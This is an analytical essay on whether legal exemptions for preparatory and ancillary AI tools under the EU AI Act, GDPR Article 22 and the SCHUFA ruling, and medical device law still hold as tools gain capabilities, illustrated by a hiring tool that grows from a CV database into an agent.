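# Legal exemptions for preparatory and ancillary AI tools, and whether they hold as the tools improve

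## Which supporting tools are exempt, and why

A preparatory-task exemption frees a tool from legal duties because the tool only prepares or supports a decision that a person makes. Such exemptions exist in the law on artificial intelligence, data protection and medical devices. Lawmakers' examples tend to be simple tools, such as software that indexes files, translates documents or spots duplicate forms. Developers now sell tools that can read an application, judge it and write the reply, and some of them may fit the wording of the same exemptions.

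An ancillary task is an auxiliary task that does not affect the substance of a decision, such as scheduling an interview or anonymising documents. Few people object to exempting tools that do this work. Exemption is less clear-cut for tools whose output the decision-maker reads before deciding. A summary or search result may only support the decision, but it can also determine the outcome if the decision-maker looks no further.

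### The reasons for an exemption

The plainest reason for exempting supporting tools is that the full legal duties would be out of proportion to the risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes that category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A firm that had to meet all these duties for a program that turns scanned CVs into text would spend a good deal of money and protect almost nobody. EU lawmakers argued similarly in the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, that some tasks are so narrow that they carry only limited risks, and that doing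 them with AI in a sensitive field does not raise those risks.

Exemptions also narrow laws that are drafted broadly. A law that covers a whole activity, such as recruitment, applies to every program recruiters use, including one that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications. The legislature was never worried about clerical software like this, and the exemption excludes it. The European Commission lists such an email program among its examples of exempt systems.

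The third argument for exemption is that a person is already responsible for the decision. An employer who rejects someone on a prohibited ground is liable under discrimination law whatever software they used, and a doctor is responsible for the treatment. Since the person who decides already owes the duty and can give reasons, a second set of duties on the toolmaker may look redundant. This argument is more fragile than the other two because it depends on the person really making the decision, whereas a duplicate detector is harmless because of what it does.

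### Three bodies of law

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and puts heavy duties on systems for listed uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. It exempts listed systems from these duties if they do only narrow procedural work, improve finished human work, detect departures from past decisions or prepare an assessment.

That carve-out is Article 6(3), usually called "the filter", in the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 6*. The provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, judges for itself whether the filter applies. The deployer is the party that uses the system in its work. The filter never covers a system that performs profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

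Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It does not cover decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved, although the rest of the GDPR still applies to them.

Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, so a signature alone does not qualify.

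Medical device law regulates products, including software, that their makers intend for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. It does not cover software that only handles records or appointments. The United States also excludes clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, if it meets four criteria that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

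### What the tool does, what its output changes, what the person does

Across these laws, lawmakers and courts decide which tools are exempt by asking what the tool does, how much its output affects the outcome, and what the person does with that output.

A tool's function is the easiest thing to establish, because the manual describes it. The AI Act also starts there, classifying a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Companies and inspectors can therefore classify a system before it is first sold, but they have to rely on the provider's own description. To limit this problem, the European Commission says that a provider that markets a system for almost any use cannot avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

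A tool's output can affect the outcome of a decision to varying degrees. Under the AI Act, the output has material influence if it affects the substance, and so the outcome, of a decision. Applying this test requires comparing the decision with the one the same person would have made without the tool, which nobody observes.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a tool's output depends on what the person receiving it does with it, so the answer can differ from one customer to the next. Nathan Genicot makes this point in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), a commentary on the SCHUFA ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that relies on it alone, and as one factor among several at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. Genicot also points out that the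 agency must give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score.

Because these are separate tests, a tool can pass one and fail another. If a program ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file carefully and often disagrees with the ranking, the decision is not solely automated under the GDPR, but the program is still high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission holds that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

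An exemption can also come into doubt when the tool stays the same. The Commission's draft exempts a program that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", with staff following up any problem by hand. If an employer dropped the follow-up and automatically rejected every unconfirmed applicant, the program would do the same narrow task, but the rejections would look very much like solely automated decisions.

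### A tool for job applications in five steps

Consider a firm that buys a tool for handling job applications and gets a more capable version every so often. The tool gains functions in five steps:

1. It files CVs in a database that recruiters can search.
2. It summarises each CV.
3. It scores how well each applicant fits the job.
4. It produces a shortlist.
5. It works as an agent, meaning software that carries out a chain of actions on its own. It files, summarises, scores and shortlists, and then drafts the rejection letters.

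The recruiter's formal role stays the same because they sign every decision at every step, but the material they have when signing changes. With the database, the recruiter picks the search terms and reads the CVs that come up. With summaries, the recruiter reads a paragraph per applicant and opens the original when something in the paragraph prompts it, so omissions are hard to notice. With scores, the recruiter gets a suggested reading order, which in a busy week may determine who gets read at all. With a shortlist, some files are never opened. By the last step, the recruiter could spend the whole day reading letters without seeing an application.

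The two ends of this scale are fairly clear under the AI Act. The European Commission exempts a searchable CV database but treats scores, rankings and shortlists as high-risk, even if recruiters can override them. Scoring a person's fitness for a job also very likely counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption whatever the task.

The summary in step 2 is harder to classify. The Commission's recruitment examples do not include a plain CV summary. The Commission regards sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory, and "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk. A summary could be either, depending on what it leaves out and whether anyone also reads the CV.

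How soon a tool can move up these steps depends on its underlying model, and models have improved quickly. One current measure of this progress is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. AI agents receive the client's brief and files from real freelance projects, in fields from architecture and video to data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

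In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic presented a successor on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) gives the successor's score as 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the version released two months earlier.

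The index measures finished freelance work, so it is only an indirect guide to software that advises recruiters, judges or doctors. AI also still fails most of the index's projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees. A tool that does professional work two times in five is arguably more awkward for the argument about exemptions than a hopeless or flawless one, because it invites reliance and still needs a careful reviewer.

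Careful review can be laborious. In one of the index's projects, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model itself was untextured and misshapen. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted about 6%. The Center attributes the gap to the judge's limited ability to use the software needed to inspect the work. A recruiter who can read the CVs but has time only for the summaries is not much better able to catch errors.

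### Three meanings of "erode"

The claim that an exemption is eroding can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

Courts or regulators may read the law more narrowly, so that fewer tools qualify for an exemption under the same wording. The SCHUFA ruling reduced what falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR in this way. The European Commission also leans toward a narrow reading of the AI Act's exemptions, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say.

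The exemptions can also change because the law is amended. Article 6 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add or modify the filter's conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Amendments can therefore widen or narrow the exemption, but none may lower the overall level of protection. EU legislators have already postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission now gives the date as 2 December 2027, so the filter exempts providers from duties that do not yet apply to anyone.

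A regulator can also reach much the same result without changing the text, through enforcement discretion, which means stating that it will not enforce a rule that still applies in law. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has done this for some kinds of health software.

The remaining possibility is that the wording stays the same while the tools come to do more than it was meant to cover. Recital 53 lists searching and text processing as preparatory tasks. The drafters presumably pictured a recruiter typing "forklift licence" into a CV database and getting the CVs that contain those words. With a language model behind the same search box, the recruiter can ask for a ranked shortlist of the ten best applicants, though the product's name and most of its manual need not change.

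The way people use a tool can change even when the software does not. A recruiter might open every CV in the first month but only one in ten by the end of the year. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. The exemption then covers as many tools as before, but the reason for granting it has weakened, even if nobody has amended or reinterpreted the law.

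This kind of change is harder to detect than a judgment or an amendment because it leaves no document behind. Researchers most often use the override rate, the share of cases in which the person departs from the tool's output. But a recruiter who overrides the tool in 2% of cases may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking its output. Distinguishing the two also requires knowing in which cases the tool was wrong.

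## How the EU AI Act exempts preparatory tasks

Of the three bodies of law, only the AI Act has an exemption that names preparatory tasks, and the original proposal did not contain it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classed every system for a listed use as high-risk. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, thought this too broad. In December 2022 it proposed excluding from the high-risk category any system whose output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. Under this proposal, the Commission would define "purely accessory" later.

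The European Parliament adopted a different text in June 2023. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, and a provider who believed its system posed no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. Negotiators spent the rest of the year turning these ideas into a list of exempt types of task. In September, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked them to drop the filter because it would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. In October, Parliament's legal service criticised a draft for leaving too much to providers and giving too little legal certainty. The final Act kept the filter but closed it to systems that perform profiling.

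The Council's wording would have based the exemption entirely on how much the output counted in the decision. The final Article 6(3) relies mostly on the kind of task, which a provider can largely determine from its own manual. Lawmakers kept the Council's test in the opening sentence, and much of the difficulty in applying the filter comes from combining the two tests.

### The four conditions

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the fullest account of how the filter should work. They missed the original deadline of 2 February, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes. A system needs to meet only one of the filter's four conditions, and the list is closed. The filter applies only to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, not to those that are high-risk as regulated products or their safety components,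 which is how AI in medical devices usually comes under the Act.

A system may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. For the European Commission, such tasks include changes to the format, structure or presentation of data, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for. A program in a visa office can scan files, convert them to text, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, suggests a next step or labels material as "useful" or "less useful", because these tasks involve assessing what the official should look at.

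A system may also qualify because it improves the result of work that a person has already completed. The simplest example is polishing the language of a finished text. Programs that flag errors or contradictions in finished work also qualify. The Commission notes that the legislature wrote "improve" rather than "review", so a program that checks a human plan and returns a substantially different solution does not qualify. It adds that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. This condition is difficult for an error-checker to meet if read literally, since an official who learns of a contradiction may well change the decision. The Commission presumably means that the program must not make the change itself.

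The condition on decision-making patterns is the most permissive. It allows a program to compare a teacher's grades with the teacher's earlier grading and report anomalies, so that a person can reconsider the grade. According to the European Commission, the human assessment must be complete before the comparison starts, and the program must not derive criteria from past decisions and propose a new result. Whoever reconsiders the decision must look at the original evidence again, along with the program's output. The program should also describe the discrepancy, because a flag alone is not enough for that review.

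Preparatory tasks, the fourth kind of exempt task, come before the assessment. Recital 53 requires the possible impact of their output on that assessment to be "very low". The European Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final decision. The output must be a general input. If the system produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive and the task no longer preparatory.

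The Commission gives the example of a program for officials who decide on public benefits. The program supplies the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and any internal guidelines. It probably qualifies for the exemption because it does not "analyse nor evaluate the concrete cases at hand". A tool that first read the applicant's file and then picked out the provisions that matter to the case would be much more useful to the official, but it would probably not qualify.

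### Material influence and profiling

Article 6(3) opens with a general rule that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. It is unclear whether this rule is a separate test or only the reason for the four conditions. The European Commission's position seems to support both readings. It says that a system which meets one condition needs no separate risk assessment, even though certain risks might remain, but also that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the opening rule. A provider therefore cannot argue that its tool's effect on the decision is irrelevant because the task is small and well defined.

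A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when no customer has yet used the output to decide anything. The Commission therefore infers the output's influence from the tool's design or from an assumption about its users. It treats a background-check tool for job applicants as high-risk partly because human review is only formally part of the process and the output "heavily influences" who advances. It similarly assumes that caseworkers at employment agencies may rely on a ranking when they have many applications to process.

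These assumptions are plausible, but the provider of an exempt tool assumes the opposite about its own customers, and the draft does not require it to test that assumption. People may also rely more on accurate, well-written output than on clumsy output, so a tool could gain influence over decisions without taking on any new task.

The rule that systems that profile people cannot be exempt is easier to apply. Since an AI system always processes data automatically, the European Commission has providers check only whether the system uses personal data and whether it aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them. Customs software that estimates whether a consignment breaks import rules does not profile traders either, even if it uses information about them, because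 it evaluates the goods.

A tool whose task would otherwise qualify for the exemption loses it if the tool profiles people. The Commission describes a program that looks for departures from a company's past hiring practice, which fits the condition on decision-making patterns. If the program also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, it profiles them and is no longer exempt. A program that audits anonymised records of finished hiring rounds remains exempt. Neither result depends on whether the program materially influences decisions.

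### Human review, combined systems and general-purpose tools

The European Commission sensibly does not let human review take a system out of the high-risk category. Human oversight is one of the duties of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid those duties by promising oversight. The human's role is still evidence of what the tool does. For example, a provider that claims its tool improves finished work has to show that a person finishes the work first.

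Providers also cannot avoid the duties by dividing a product into smaller programs. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A procedural or preparatory function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the case. A CV parser that only fills a database meets this condition, but it very likely does not if it also supplies the fields from which another program calculates a score.

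General-purpose assistants raise a different problem, since their providers may never mention hiring or asylum. The European Commission holds that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Improvements in a tool can therefore directly affect its legal status. Nobody would have expected an early chatbot to compare two hundred CVs with a job description, but if a current one can, the same open-ended marketing may now make it high-risk.

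A provider can still avoid this by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials, including sales demonstrations. The customer then bears the consequences, because under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear when ordinary use amounts to such a change. For example, a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into an office assistant and asks for the best three has used it for selection without altering the software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

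The firm in that position may get little help from the original provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the original provider to give a new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures. This requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer could then have all the duties of a provider without knowing how the system works.

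### The job-application tool under the draft

The Commission's recruitment examples settle most of the five steps by which the job-application tool gains functions.

The European Commission exempts the searchable database in step 1 as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision for preparatory tasks. The slip is harmless because a task done before the assessment can meet both conditions. The Commission's example of a tool for finding candidates is more troublesome. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience or technical skills, and the tool searches social media, job boards and the agency's own CV database and generates a shortlist. The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk and accepts no exemption.

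Yet a recruiter who searches a CV database also enters criteria and gets back a list of people. If a language model runs the search, it determines whether six years of running a warehouse counts as "logistics experience". The Commission does not say how much interpretation a search function can involve before it becomes a tool for selecting candidates.

The scores in step 3 are high-risk because they evaluate candidates. The European Commission interprets evaluation as covering qualitative judgements as well as numbers, so replacing "82 out of 100" with "strong fit" would not change the classification. The output doesn't have to determine who gets the job, as long as it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by giving some applicants priority. The Commission also treats analysing and filtering applications as a continuum, because "analysis that influences access to later stages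 operates de facto as filtering". The shortlist in step 4 is high-risk for the same reasons.

At step 5, the agent also drafts the rejection letters and counts as a single system, so even its filing function loses the exemption it had at step 1. A program that only fills in a standard rejection letter after a recruiter has decided would probably be exempt, by analogy with the email that confirms receipt of an application. The agent's letter, by contrast, follows from its own shortlist.

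A vendor could also lose the exemption by adding a feature that looks much less important and that most customers would consider an improvement. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required qualifications into a job description is exempt. If the program instead works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because the requirements strongly affect who can get the job and may repeat biases in past recruitment.

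### Close cases in hiring, asylum and the courts

The Commission places similar tools on opposite sides of the line in other fields too.

| Field | Exempt or outside the listed use | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Filing CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Finding people who match a recruiter's criteria and producing a shortlist |
| Asylum | Highlighting word-for-word differences between two statements | Identifying differences that bear on the applicant's credibility |
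| Asylum | Extracting all location metadata from a phone | Analysing phone data to check the route an applicant describes |
| Courts | Sorting incoming claims by type of case | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| Courts | Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of the case |

In each row, the high-risk tool makes a judgement that the official, judge or recruiter would otherwise have made. The draft works fairly well for tools like these because the judgement is visible as a separate function. If a provider adds a credibility label to its comparison program, it has clearly changed the program's purpose, and the exemption ends without a court or regulator reinterpreting the law.

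Search tools are harder to classify. For example, court staff and the public can search a national case-law database with classical operators or in natural language, and the database can summarise published decisions and search results. The European Commission treats all of this as narrow procedural work. But a judge can also type in the facts of a pending case, and the database will then select precedents by analysing those facts, which the Commission considers high-risk. The same software could therefore be classified either way, depending on how the provider describes its purpose.

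A preparatory tool can lose its exemption when it is combined with other functions. In a European Commission example, a court tool for repetitive cases extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups claims with similar facts. On its own, this is preparatory and could be exempt. If the tool also searches previous decisions for similar reasoning and suggests passages for the judgment based on earlier outcomes, the whole tool is high-risk and the fact extraction is no longer exempt.

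### Where summaries fall

A summary may or may not qualify for the exemption, and the European Commission treats summaries differently across fields. In asylum cases, the Commission exempts systems that transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or produce "neutral summaries" for the file, provided they do not advise on next steps or suggest an outcome. A system also loses the exemption if it introduces anything the applicant did not say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the legal framework.

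Software that transcribes court hearings is outside the listed use altogether, because transcribing is not researching or interpreting the facts, even though errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. The Commission says this could change if a system also summarises or selects the key arguments. It treats a program that turns a judgment into a plain-language summary for the public as ancillary, since the judge has already decided the case. This is in line with Recital 61, which keeps purely administrative support for the courts out of the high-risk category.

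The CV summary in step 2 of the job-application tool remains unclassified. Software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use, but a summary alters that history, at least by shortening it. If a recruiter reads only the summary, it will also influence the shortlist, as the high-risk competence profiles do.

The Commission does not explain why a tool that picks out the important details of an asylum interview is preparatory, while one that picks out the main arguments in a court case may not be. One possible reason is that weighing the parties' arguments is the core of a judge's work, so a tool that selects the main ones does part of the judge's job. But an asylum officer also has to decide which parts of an interview matter, and may have to judge whether a person's fear is well founded from a few details in a long conversation.

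Elsewhere in its asylum examples, the European Commission treats omission as a reason to refuse an exemption. A program that organises the case file must not omit any item, and one that extracts phone metadata must present all the location data without prioritising any of it. No summary could meet that standard, so "neutral" must mean something weaker when applied to summaries. The faults the Commission names are all things a summary might add. A summary could avoid all of them and still leave out the sentence in which the applicant mentions a threat. Experiments would have to test whether any summary can be neutral in its effect on the reader. This matters in practice because Britain's Home Office has already tried a tool that summarises asylum interviews.

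A similar doubt applies to the Commission's example of a program that reconstructs a timeline of events from the evidence in a court case. The Commission places the program outside the listed use because it organises the material without analysing or evaluating it. That holds if the documents agree. But if two witnesses give different dates for the same meeting, the program must either show both dates or choose one, and choosing one means evaluating the evidence.

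### Who checks the provider's claim

According to the European Commission, a provider that claims an exemption must write down the system's intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not perform profiling. The provider must complete this assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to the national body that enforces the Act, called a market surveillance authority, on request. The Commission also encourages organisations that buy such systems to look them up in the database.

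If the claim is correct, the high-risk duties do not apply to deployers or providers. The exemption for preparatory work is based on the assumption that a person will carry out the real assessment afterwards, but the Act's high-risk rules do not require deployers of exempt systems to arrange competent human oversight, as they do for high-risk systems. An employer that stops reading CVs and relies on an exempt program breaches nothing in the high-risk chapter, unless it has changed the program's intended purpose and so become a provider. It may still breach other laws, in particular the GDPR.

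Authorities check a system after it is on the market, which is a weaker safeguard than the prior notification Parliament wanted in 2023. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can evaluate a system it suspects the provider has misclassified and require the provider to make it comply. It can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the high-risk rules. A provider that made an honest mistake would apparently have to correct it but would not be fined for the misclassification.

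Some of this work will go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Office has exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. There are exceptions, notably where a sector has its own supervisor. The Office would normally check the exemption claim if a model developer sold its own recruitment assistant, but a national authority would check it if an independent software firm built the assistant on the same model. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

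### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council refused, and wrote in the preamble of the amending regulation that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They did shorten the form, so providers no longer have to summarise the grounds for the exemption or list the member states in which they have sold the system.

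The remaining registration details include the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A rejected applicant or a journalist can find out that a provider claims its CV tool performs a preparatory task, but not the reasoning behind the claim. An authority can still demand the full assessment, though it has less information for choosing which providers to ask. Systems used in policing, migration and asylum are registered in a non-public section of the database. A program that produces "neutral" summaries of asylum interviews would be registered there.

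The same regulation postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027, and lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by then had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The delay also lengthens a grace period for older products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm could therefore install a CV-scoring tool in 2027 and use it for years without the provider ever having met those requirements.

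The AI Act's preamble says that any significant design change brings in the full duties, but it does not say whether replacing the language model counts. The obvious way to improve the scoring tool is to put a newer model behind the same screen. Providers have a reason to describe such upgrades as minor, especially if they also claim an exemption under the filter.

The Commission's power to amend the four conditions lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and is extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can block an individual amendment within three months, or six if the period is extended, and either can withdraw the power. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year. The power to amend the conditions lets it respond to changes in the technology much faster than new legislation would. But to tighten a condition, it would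 need to know how exempt systems affect decisions, and neither the registration form nor the provider's assessment has to include evidence of that.

The Commission extended the consultation on its draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading even though it is not binding, and advises any provider that departs from it to keep a written record of its reasons. That advice is hard for a vendor of CV summaries to follow, because the draft gives no clear position on them.

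## When a preparatory score counts as a decision under the GDPR

An employer that relies too heavily on an exempt program may break the GDPR even if it complies with the AI Act. Article 22 applies to decisions, so a court has to find out how an organisation actually reached one. The article seemed to concern only the organisation that made the decision until the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 extended it to a company that only supplies a score.

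### The wording of Article 22 and its forerunners

The idea comes from the French data protection act of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted this second rule. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance on their creditworthiness or performance at work.

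When the European Commission presented a draft of the Directive in 1992, it feared that a computer's result would look so objective that the person deciding would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is automation bias, which can occur only if a person is involved in the decision. Yet the word "solely" seemed to limit the rule to decisions in which no person took part.

In January 2014, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on a woman's request to know how SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had calculated her score. It held that scoring led to an automated decision only if the lender relied on the score alone, without examining the case further. The rule on automated decisions did not apply if the score was merely the basis for a decision that a person still had to make. The court also allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret.

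The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018 and kept the word "solely". Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of automated decisions.

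The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on Article 22 in February 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

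In the same guidelines, however, the authorities accept that fully automated sifting may be necessary to draw up a shortlist when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, and so may fall under the contract exception. If it does, the employer owes the applicants the safeguards but does not have to read the CVs first.

### The refused loan and SCHUFA's defence

The guidelines dealt with the organisation that makes the decision and the staff who sign it. They did not settle how the GDPR applies to a separate company that calculates and sells a score.

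In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Genicot, Verfassungsblog) and explained in broad terms that it groups people with comparable characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as their group has behaved. It would not disclose which characteristics it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions about contracts.

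The argument for a preparatory-task exemption rests on the same idea, which the Federal Court of Justice had accepted in 2014. In June 2020 the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint for a different reason, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on credit scoring. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. In that procedure the national court establishes the facts and the Court of Justice interprets the EU law that applies to them.

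In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

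It spent little time on automation. SCHUFA's work was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated.

The effect on OQ was decisive, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' findings about banks to assess it. When a consumer applies for a loan with an insufficient score, the bank refuses "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a determining role and calculating it is itself a decision.

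### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court of Justice of the EU supported this reading by considering what would happen if calculating the score were only "a preparatory act" and the bank alone made the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under Article 22, since it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain its refusal but generally could not, since it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. A person could therefore get no useful explanation from either company, which the court called a risk of circumventing Article 22.

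This argument is strong where two organisations share the work. It also concerns splitting a process into parts, which is how the European Commission now approaches several AI systems that jointly influence a decision.

The Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. A credit agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores therefore needs one of the three exceptions, as well as having to explain its scores. The German rules on credit scoring might have provided one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that they were enough, because they regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that a national law authorising such scoring must still respect the GDPR's general principles, and that such a law cannot fix in advance how an agency's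 interests weigh against those of the people it scores.

### What the scorer cannot know

SCHUFA's score became a decision because of how banks used it. Genicot objects that a credit agency cannot foresee how its customers will use a score. The AI Act avoids this difficulty by relying on a system's intended purpose.

The difficulty is greater because landlords, employers and insurers, as well as lenders, use credit scores. One solution proposed on Verfassungsblog is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. Genicot points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies, for a reasonable fee, to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever anyone later does with the score.

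The American rule would solve only part of the problem, though, because it requires disclosure but does not prohibit scoring. If every score counted as a decision under Article 22, an agency would need a contract, a law or explicit consent even for a score that its customer barely looks at. A less drastic rule would require an explanation of every score and apply the prohibition only to scores on which customers draw strongly.

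The agency's ignorance is also easy to overstate. A credit agency knows that its customers are lenders and what they buy the score for. It can ask them whether they apply a cut-off, and it can write limits into its contracts. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data must already be able to demonstrate that it complies. But the customers have a reason to understate their reliance on the score, because a bank that admits refusing everyone below a threshold may put both its supplier and itself in breach of the law.

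Another objection concerns the word "solely". Genicot observes that the Court seems to have swapped two of its conditions. It considered whether the matter was important enough when asking if there was a decision, and whether the score determined the outcome for OQ when asking about its effects. As a result, nobody applying the automation condition to the agency has to establish how much work the bank's employees did.

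A loan officer might spend twenty minutes on each file with a low score, check the applicant's bank statements, and still refuse nearly every time. The bank can argue that a person was meaningfully involved, so Article 22 does not cover its refusal. The credit agency that supplied the score can hardly argue the same, since nobody there reviewed anything and the officer's conclusions still follow the score. One refused loan could then involve a solely automated decision by the agency and a human decision by the bank.

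Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of Article 22. If it is meant to put a person in charge of the outcome, the officer already fills that role. If it is also meant to let people find out how a machine assessed them, the officer can't help, because she doesn't know either. The Court's argument about the gap in protection fits the second purpose better.

### What "in almost all cases" proves

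The factual finding deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a high refusal rate shows that the bank's decisions agree with the score without showing how many of them the score caused.

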